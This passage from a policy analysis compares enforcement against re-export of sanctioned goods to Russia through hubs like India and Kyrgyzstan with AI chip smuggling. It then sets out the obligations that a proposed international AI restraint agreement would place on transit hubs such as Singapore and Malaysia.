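For Turkey, the Bank of Finland researchers found that prices of sanctioned goods had risen by 25–55% relative to other exports to Russia. Suppose that increase were a Turkish trader's whole margin. Under the break-even model used earlier for AI chips, with a purchase cost of 100, other costs of 10 and a loss of 100 if caught, reselling would become unprofitable once the chance of seizure passed 7% at the lower margin or 18% at the higher one. A hub that earns thin margins on a forbidden trade should therefore be fairly easy to discourage.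 Chinese sellers have higher margins, and their government isn't trying to stop them.

### What made the hubs act

India responded fastest. The US deputy treasury secretary reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association in July 2024, warning that banks could face penalties for handling payments for sensitive goods sold to Russia. An executive order of December 2023 had let the Treasury cut such banks off from the American financial system. India's exports in the affected group of goods peaked in August and had fallen 95% by September.

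The timing is suggestive, but Risinger and colleagues also credit Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade, and a few large orders could have ended by chance. Malaysia's exports of a different group of goods peaked in the same month and then collapsed. Risinger and colleagues give no cause for the collapse, though worried banks would be a natural explanation.

Banks are a sensitive target because they handle far more lawful business than forbidden business. A trader who makes his living from one smuggling route may accept the risk of a penalty, but a bank with thousands of other customers will usually drop him. This pressure works quickly because it needs no new law in the hub, but it also leaves no lasting controls there if the US government loses interest.

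The EU first tried to stop re-exports to Russia through private contracts. Article 12g of its main sanctions regulation requires EU exporters of listed goods, firearms and some aviation products to forbid resale to Russia in their sales contracts. The rule has applied since March 2024 to contracts signed on or after 19 December 2023, and since 2025 to older ones. The European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024) advises exporters not to sell to anyone who refuses the clause.

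The Commission's model text requires much more of the buyer than an end-user statement does. The buyer must try to keep later resellers from breaking the ban, monitor them, and answer the seller's questions within two weeks. If the buyer breaks these terms, the seller may end the contract and claim a penalty set as a percentage of the contract's value. The seller must also report any breach to its own government. These terms work without the hub government, because an EU company can sue its customer for breach of contract whatever the local export law says.

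Sales to 11 partner countries were exempt from the clause as of June 2024. Singapore was not among them, despite its own ban on sending listed goods to Russia, so a German company selling listed microchips there has to include the clause.

The clause does not seem to have been enough in Kyrgyzstan. The EU found that the country's imports of listed European goods from January to October 2025 were almost 800% above the pre-war level, even though the rule already covered both old and new contracts. Some sellers may have ignored the rule, and some buyers may have signed and resold the goods anyway.

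In April 2026 the EU banned exports of metalworking machining centres and network equipment to Kyrgyzstan. It was the first use of an "anti-circumvention" power that had existed since 2023. RFE/RL explains that the power doesn't require proof that anyone broke sanctions on purpose. The Council based the ban on trade data and on Kyrgyz authorities' failure, despite repeated requests, to adopt or enforce sufficient measures.

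Kyrgyzstan's government accused the EU of double standards and said it acted strictly within its own laws and international obligations, according to Fergana's *Kyrgyzstan accused the EU of double standards*. But within months its justice ministry suspended 50 firms over risky transactions, as the sanctions data company Kharon reports. The suspensions do not establish that listed goods stopped flowing, and it may not be possible to tell from Kyrgyz statistics. In 2025 Kyrgyzstan recorded $4.8 billion of trade from China, while China recorded nearly $22 billion of exports to Kyrgyzstan. That gap is much wider than the one Epoch AI found for servers sent from Malaysia to China.

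The EU's data test has some advantages over the American licence rule of November 2026. It names the goods, publishes the increase that prompted the ban and restricts only those goods. The EU has also shown that companies can get off its lists. In the same regulation it removed five foreign financial firms that had closed their loopholes, while adding four others. A hub government can see roughly what it would have to change under the EU's test, but Singapore and Malaysia can't yet tell this from the BIS criteria.

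The EU has been cautious about using the power on bigger trading partners. Its April 2026 package put tighter controls on individual companies in Hong Kong, Turkey and the UAE but did not restrict exports to those places as a whole (EEAS's *Russian energy revenues, trade, crypto and military industries targeted in 20th round*). Ukraine's sanctions envoy wants the power used more broadly and cites at least €47 million of sanctioned goods that went through Hong Kong (Ukrinform's *Ukraine urges EU to stop re-export schemes used to circumvent sanctions*). The EU started with Kyrgyzstan, where European exporters had little lawful trade to lose.

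### How AI chips compare

| | Khan network's parts | Goods for Russia | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Any good machine shop | Many firms in many countries | One dominant designer, few foundries and server makers |
| Value of a known flow | RM13 million over nine months | $137 million in one hub's peak month | At least $510 million in about three weeks, allegedly |
| Identifying the goods | Experts unsure from photographs | Mostly by product code | Serial number or signed reply |
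| Lawful demand in hubs | Similar parts for oil and water treatment | Large | Large |
| Basis of the controls | UN resolution since 2004 | A coalition of states | The United States, mostly alone |
| Useful to a buyer in another country without being moved | No | No | Yes |

The biggest advantage AI chip controls have over earlier regimes is the small number of makers. The EU had to write its resale ban into the contracts of every exporter of 50 product types, and Russia could still turn to Chinese factories for much of what it lost. Chinese buyers have no comparable second source for Nvidia's chips, as their willingness to pay rising black-market prices shows. A resale ban in Nvidia's and the server makers' contracts would also deter buyers more than a penalty would, since a buyer caught breaking it could lose access to the best chips. It would not stop shell companies that need only one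 delivery, which would still sign the contract and disappear.

Identifiable units would help most in hubs where trade statistics cannot reveal diversion. India's surge in exports to Russia stood out because those exports were normally small. Malaysia's chip imports look more like Hong Kong's microchip trade, where lawful demand hides unlawful trade and only a check on particular machines could separate the two. The Malaysian police could not trace SCOPE's parts past Dubai through the factory's papers, but a GPU can be identified wherever it is found.

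The lack of a multilateral mandate for chip controls is a weakness, though the precedents suggest that it affects how quickly hubs act less than one might expect. Malaysia took six years to pass a law that the Security Council had made compulsory, while India's trade fell within about two months of a warning from one government. A mandate matters more because it limits the defences a hub can offer. Kyrgyzstan says that it meets its international obligations, and Singapore and Malaysia say much the same about chips. A government could not say that if it allowed exports of centrifuge parts to a terrorist group.

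None of the earlier cases involved remote access. A Russian factory can't use a machine tool in Bishkek until someone takes it across the border, and the crossing leaves a gap in some country's trade figures. When a Chinese company rents servers in Johor, Malaysian and Chinese customs have nothing to record, so the kind of evidence the EU used against Kyrgyzstan would not show a problem with the hub.

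## What a restraint agreement would have to require of hubs

A restraint agreement would be an international agreement limiting who may build or train the most advanced AI, and so who may hold large numbers of chips. None is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and monitors any above 10²². Each member state, or party, would have to keep its larger groups of AI chips at declared sites that inspectors can enter to check compliance.

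### How it would differ from the American controls

Singapore says it has no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral controls. A hub that joined a restraint agreement would take on its own obligation, to China as well as to the United States, which would remove much of the case for neutrality. Under the draft, sales of AI chips between parties have a presumption of approval, so a Singapore trader could openly send H100s to Shenzhen. Diversion would mean moving chips out of the declared system, whether to a non-party state or to a secret site in Nevada.

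The limits would also apply to the states that wrote them. American and Chinese companies would have to declare their own data centres, whereas the American rule of November 2026 does not restrict what Chinese customers rent inside the United States. The draft's international Coalition Technical Body would keep the records and coordinate inspections, so a hub would no longer depend on what BIS chose to tell it.

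In return, the hub would have to meet a much stricter standard. The American limit on renting to Chinese companies starts at 758 H100s in one data centre. The draft requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so three ordinary eight-GPU servers in the same building would qualify. According to the draft, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which training is banned. On the same assumptions, the 27 servers that Greg Lui allegedly ordered would take about 54 days. American controls can still slow China's AI industry if a shipment of that size gets through, but the same shipment could be enough to break a training ban.

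### What the published proposals provide

The draft requires sending and receiving states to notify the technical body at least 14 days before any planned transfer of AI chips, wait for its approval, and agree with it on routing, custody and receipt. Inspectors may watch the transfer. The draft mentions transport hubs only once, in a list of places that inspectors can enter while states are gathering their chips into declared sites.

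These rules give no role to a state whose companies only bill for the chips, because it neither sends nor receives them. The draft also bars each "Party" from making unauthorised sales, but unlike its article on training, that clause does not mention companies within the party's jurisdiction. Lawyers could argue over whether it covers a private Singapore firm that buys servers in Taiwan and has them delivered to Malaysia. The articles do not mention brokers or free trade zones, and they set out no duties for a state when chips stay on an aircraft during a stopover.

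Other proposals include useful tools but do not assign them to hubs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that companies document every transfer along the supply chain and that member states share a list of countries under export control. Exports to those countries would in effect need a licence from an international authority. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine a global chip register with customer checks and export controls. They warn that unenforced rules are ignored, and that enforcement invites covert evasion unless compliance is verified.

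Ansari notes that export controls rely on someone being able to detect diversion through third countries but do not provide the means to do so. The ten obligations below are meant to fill that gap. The last column shows which parts come from published proposals and which are inferred from the smuggling cases and the hubs' laws.

| Obligation | Who carries it out | Record it leaves | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
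| Common control list | Trade ministry | Dated list and changes | Draft leaves the definition to an annex |
| Permits for transit, transshipment and re-export | Customs | Permit with serial numbers and destination | Transfer approval in the draft; hub permits inferred |
| Reports on goods billed in the hub but delivered elsewhere | Buying or invoicing company | Deal report with delivery address | Inferred |
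| Licences for resellers and forwarders | Trade ministry | Licence and handling log | Inferred |
| Disclosure of true owners | Buyers, company registry | Ownership filing | Proposed for cloud customers; extension to buyers inferred |
| Register of chips and transfers | Owners, trade ministry, technical body | Serial number, holder and site | In the draft; coverage of small lots inferred |
| Checks on data centre customers | Data centre operators | Customer file and chip-hours used | Proposed; adding up across operators inferred |
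| Access for inspectors | Police and technical body | Inspection report | In the draft; access to business records extended |
| Offence of false end-use declaration | Police and prosecutors | Signed declaration | Inferred |
| Deadlines for evidence requests | Justice ministry | Dated log of requests and replies | Draft has deadlines for explanations; extension to evidence inferred |

### Chips that pass through the hub

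A hub can control only the chips its law covers. Singapore's list does not cover an individual H100, while Malaysia's directive probably does. A common list would stop traders from exploiting this difference. Aarne and Petrie think the American definition of an advanced chip is a useful starting point, and expect governments to keep renegotiating the thresholds.

The list is most likely to fail because updates take effect too late. The draft lets the head of the technical body immediately change the size at which clusters are monitored if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. Singapore's latest control list took effect two months after the ministry published it. At that speed, an emergency change could expire before it applied there, so a hub would need a law that adopts such changes automatically.

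The agreement would require permits for servers that can now probably pass through the free trade zone at Changi without one. Customs would need to see the technical body's approval for the same serial numbers before the chips moved on. Officers would not have to judge what the buyer intends, and for goods that stay on board they could run the check before landing. But a smuggler who declares his servers as ordinary computers would never apply for a permit. Customs would catch him only if officers opened the boxes or somebody earlier in the chain had reported the shipment.

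### Companies that never touch the chips

When controlled chips are billed in the hub but delivered elsewhere, any local company that buys, sells or arranges the deal would have to report the supplier, the payer, the delivery address and the declared user to the trade ministry, and the serial numbers once it had them. The ministry would pass the report to the technical body, which could compare it with the receiving state's import record. Singapore could build this duty on its existing brokering rules.

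Companies could evade the agreement by moving their invoicing offices to a state outside it, so suppliers would have to refuse orders from companies not registered in a member state.

Hubs would have to license middlemen, including resellers and freight forwarders. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a few large distributors, such as Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell mainly to resellers, and many small resellers operate around the world. A licensed reseller would have to keep the order, the end-user statement and the serial numbers together. A forwarder would have to scan the machines at each handover, report any request to repack them in unmarked boxes, and refuse to be named as the end user, as forwarders allegedly were in the ALX case.

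This approach is weak against a new company with a clean record and nothing to lose. A deposit, returned when the chips reach their declared site, would give the company something to lose. In the break-even model, with a resale price of 150, a shell company that risks only the goods stops making money once the chance of seizure passes 27%. A deposit worth half the purchase price lowers that threshold to 20%. Deposits would also tie up honest small dealers' cash, so a regulator might waive them for companies with a record of completed deliveries.

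The draft presumes denial for sales to non-party states or "entities outside a Party State", which seems to test where the buyer is located. A company from a non-party state could pass that test by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. Buyers would therefore have to disclose who ultimately owns and controls them. They would also have to report changes, because customer checks of the kind Avellar and Grunewald describe happen before a sale and cannot monitor the buyer afterwards. A company register would still miss owners who hide behind nominee directors. Banks could catch some of them by comparing the payer with the declared owner, since in several of the alleged schemes the money came from someone else.

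### Chips in data centres

The draft would require Malaysia to compile a chip inventory, which it now lacks. Each party would give the technical body a list of its monitored clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

Small orders could escape monitoring. Two eight-GPU servers hold 16 H100s, which is at the limit but not above it, and Scher and colleagues ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside monitored clusters. A smuggler could order 100 servers in pairs for 50 companies. The draft forbids splitting up a cluster to evade the rules, but an investigator would first have to notice that the companies were connected. Its separate duty to give notice of "any planned transfer" has no minimum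 size, and a hub should read it literally. Every controlled server that enters, leaves or is billed in the hub would then go on the register, however small the order. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue for a low registration threshold, on the grounds that a register costs little to run and makes it easier to add oversight later. They also warn that governments may be able to make companies falsify records, so the technical body would need the manufacturers' lists as a check.

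Customer checks would deal with remote access. The draft focuses on how chips are used, with inspectors, cameras and other measurements at each declared site, and it lets customers from non-party states rent chips there. Operators would still have to know who those customers are, and the checks Ansari describes cover identity, true owners, key staff and stated purpose.

Ansari also points out that a customer can split its work among several providers or countries. On the draft's assumptions, 10²⁴ FLOP is about 280,000 hours of H100 time. A customer could buy 94,000 hours from each of three operators and train one model in three stages, and each operator would see only about a third of the banned amount. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If each operator set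 its warning at half the threshold, the customer would trigger none of them. An agency in the hub that added up each customer's chip-hours would detect the total, provided that the customer used the same name every time and all three operators were in the hub. If the operators were in different countries, the technical body would have to add up the hours.

### Inspectors, prosecutors and deadlines

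BIS apparently needed Megaspeed's consent to inspect it in June 2025. The draft allows a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site anywhere in a party's territory, and the party must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may search vehicles leaving the site, but this helps only if some officials are already nearby. To comply, a hub would need a law that lets its police enter a warehouse or office for the inspectors. That law should cover invoices, contracts and bank records as well as machines, because a billing hub often has only the paperwork.

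Two limits could make such inspections less useful. No party can be inspected more than 20 times a year, but Malaysia alone has far more data centre projects than that, as well as many trading companies. The Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, must also agree to each inspection. If a shell company in Singapore were buying chips for a secret Chinese or American project, the state behind it could block the inspection.

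The hub would also need a criminal offence that fits the trade better than Singapore's fraud law does. It could cover any knowingly false statement to a supplier, a forwarder, a government or the technical body about the user, place or purpose of controlled chips, even if nobody believed it. Failing to report a resale would be a separate offence, so prosecutors would not have to prove the buyer's original intent, though organisers abroad would remain hard to arrest. The form would have to ask a cloud company to name both the operator of the servers and its main tenants, which would leave less room for argument over the term "end user".

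Deadlines would help with disputes like the one over Super Micro's records. Under the draft's procedure for doubts between governments, a state must acknowledge a query within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is partly modelled, allows ten days. But a court can't use an explanation as evidence, so a separate clause might require the supplier's government to order the company to preserve its files within the same 36 hours, and to deliver ordinary sales records within, say, 30 days. A government that refused would have to give its reasons to the technical body. If it was concerned about a live investigation, it could set conditions on who may see the files. The clause would also apply to hubs, so Singapore would have to loosen the limits on what its customs service can share.

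A government could still meet every deadline with useless replies. In such cases it would help that the draft protects employees, contractors and suppliers who report concealed chips, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and offers them asylum. Singapore's server prosecutions began with an anonymous tip-off, and warehouse staff at a freight forwarder may see more than any ministry does.

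### What the hub would be owed

A hub that accepted all this would be doing much of the work of checking other countries' chips, and it would need something back.

A hub would need the suppliers' sales records most of all. Scher and colleagues want manufacturers, distributors and server makers, including Super Micro, to provide records from the previous few years so that officials can compare declared clusters with actual sales. They don't say which government would require an American company to give its records to a Malaysian ministry. Their draft promises the United States and China all of the technical body's information but makes no such promise to other parties. Without that promise, BIS could confront a hub with a discrepancy that the hub had no way to see. The hub should at least receive every register entry for chips billed, handled or installed in its territory.

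A hub's main incentive to join is assured access to chips. The draft's presumption of approval for sales between parties is better for Malaysia than the American case-by-case review, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) adds technical support for states that join. But the technical body has to approve every transfer, and any member of the Executive Council can veto its decisions. The council may also limit the world's annual chip production, with no rule for dividing the chips that are still made. A hub would be wise to ask for a guaranteed minimum supply, or at least for written reasons whenever a sale is blocked.

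Under the draft, the Executive Council's members fund the technical body, so Washington and Beijing would pay for it. The draft does not fund a hub's own customs officers, software or prosecutors. Since weak checks in one hub can undo strict ones elsewhere, the two governments would have good reason to fund the hubs' enforcement too.

Finally, a hub would need a hearing before anyone restricted it. Under the draft, the Executive Council decides whether a state has broken the rules, and may then order extra monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The accused state can send an explanation but cannot appeal to anyone independent. A fairer procedure would give it the evidence, a fixed time to reply and a review by people whom neither power had chosen alone. In urgent cases, officials could freeze the suspect consignment during the review and let the rest of the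 hub's trade continue.

### One order of 100 servers

Suppose all the obligations above are in force, and a Singapore company buys 100 servers, each with eight H100s, from a factory in Taiwan. The servers fly to a data centre in Johor, which later sells 30 of them to a company in Kuala Lumpur. The dates are illustrative, except for the 14 days' notice before each transfer.

| Day | Event | Who reports | What the register shows |
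|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Singapore company places the order and names the Johor data centre | Singapore company, to Singapore's trade ministry | An order for 800 chips |
| 30 | Factory assigns the machines and asks for approval | Factory, to the technical body | 800 serial numbers at the factory |
| 44 | Forwarder collects the servers | Factory, forwarder and Taiwanese customs | 800 in transit |
| 46 | Servers reach Johor | Malaysian customs and the data centre | 800 in Johor |
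| 100 | Data centre agrees to sell 30 servers | Data centre, to the Malaysian government and the technical body | 800 in Johor, 240 of them due to move |
| 114 | Haulier collects the 30 servers | Data centre and haulier | 560 in Johor, 240 in transit |
| 115 | Buyer confirms that it has received 29 | Buyer | 560 in Johor, 232 in Kuala Lumpur, 8 missing |

The buyer discovers within a day that a server is missing, because its count does not match the haulier's. Malaysian police would begin with the handover scans. If the data centre and the haulier both recorded 30 machines, the haulier has to explain the loss, but if the haulier recorded 29, the data centre does. Singapore's part is smaller but useful, since its ministry already has records of the original order, the declared user and who paid.

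If the buyer falsely confirms all 30 servers, the paperwork will agree but the register will be wrong. Checking the machines themselves would expose the lie, either by having each GPU sign a message or by counting the servers. Counting is easy here because an inspector can look at 30 servers in one visit. A worse case is a data centre in Johor that sells 30 of its 100 servers without telling anyone, so the register still shows all 100 there. An inspector who asked to see ten at random would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one missing. If only one were missing, the chance would be 10%, and it would be better to count them all.

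Under the laws in force in December 2026, BIS would learn of the sale to Johor, and of the resale if the parties applied for a licence. The only record in Singapore would be in the trading company's files, and Malaysia would have an ordinary import declaration. The missing server's eight chips would also fall below the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and would come to anyone's attention only if the draft's transfer rule were read literally.

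The example depends on Taiwan, which would be hard to admit as a party because of its status. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. China would have to tolerate something similar for chips. If it didn't, the first 800 serial numbers would come from the factory alone, and no government would be obliged to check them.

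### Objections from traders and governments

Honest traders would object to the delay. At the $281,000 that Lui allegedly paid for each server, the order is worth about $28 million. If the machines lose their value evenly over four years and the buyer borrows at 10%, two idle weeks cost about $380,000, or 1.3% of the price. Buyers of new servers would mostly avoid this cost because the notice period can run while the factory builds the machines, and sellers of used servers can keep using them until they ship. The delay would most hurt buyers who urgently need to replace failed machines, and the draft's exception for emergency transfers covers only safety and security.

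The number of reports would also be manageable. The draft prices 16 H100s at about $500,000. If everything Nvidia billed to Singapore in the quarter to October 2024 had been for H100s at that price, it would have come to roughly 250,000 chips. That is about 300 orders the size of the example, or around five per working day. Many real orders would be smaller, but the chips are expensive and sold in small numbers. The pause in Malaysian data centre lending suggests that uncertainty may well cost more than paperwork.

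The sovereignty objection is harder to answer. Under the draft, the United States and China can amend the agreement on their own, and the changes bind everyone. A state may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first remove or disable all its monitored clusters, which for Malaysia would mean losing most of its data centre industry. Parties also accept that others may seize or destroy hardware, by military force if necessary, to stop a dangerous project. A small state could reasonably see this as being supervised by two powerful states instead of one.

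Staying out would not protect a hub, because the draft allows the same actions against non-parties. By joining, the hub would gain written rules that also bind Washington and Beijing, which is more than BIS offers it. Whether that is enough for it to join probably depends on how much say it gets. The draft lets the Executive Council add members and invite other states to take part in its discussions as non-voting participants. Reserving a permanent seat for one hub, chosen in rotation by the others, would be a modest change, although it would also give that hub a veto.

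Some hubs would still not join the agreement. Both the draft and *Keep the Future Human* rely on loss of access to chips as the main penalty. This should work on Malaysia, whose investment plans depend on American chips. It would work much less well on a state that has warehouses and an airport but no data centres, because such a state wants the handling fees, not the computing power. For those hubs, the parties would do better to forbid their own carriers and forwarders from routing chips through any non-party. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that members could base their common controls on a list of either forbidden or permitted countries. A list of permitted countries is safer when smugglers can move, because a new hub is off limits until members add it. The paper also expresses doubt that shared controls would hold against a member that later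 decided to break them.

A supplier may still not answer. The draft gives the technical body a strong tool against factories, since production has to stop wherever tracking is not in place, and its notes suggest extending the monitoring to server assembly. A server maker that withheld its serial numbers could lose its supply of GPUs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states report suspicious shipments to their allies, but a restraint agreement needs those reports to reach rivals too.

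The tool fails if a supplier's own government protects the supplier. The United States could veto any decision against an American server maker, and China could do the same for Huawei. A hub cannot remove that veto, but it can limit the damage by insisting on a clause that bars anyone from restricting the hub over missing records if they belong to a foreign supplier and the hub asked for them on time.
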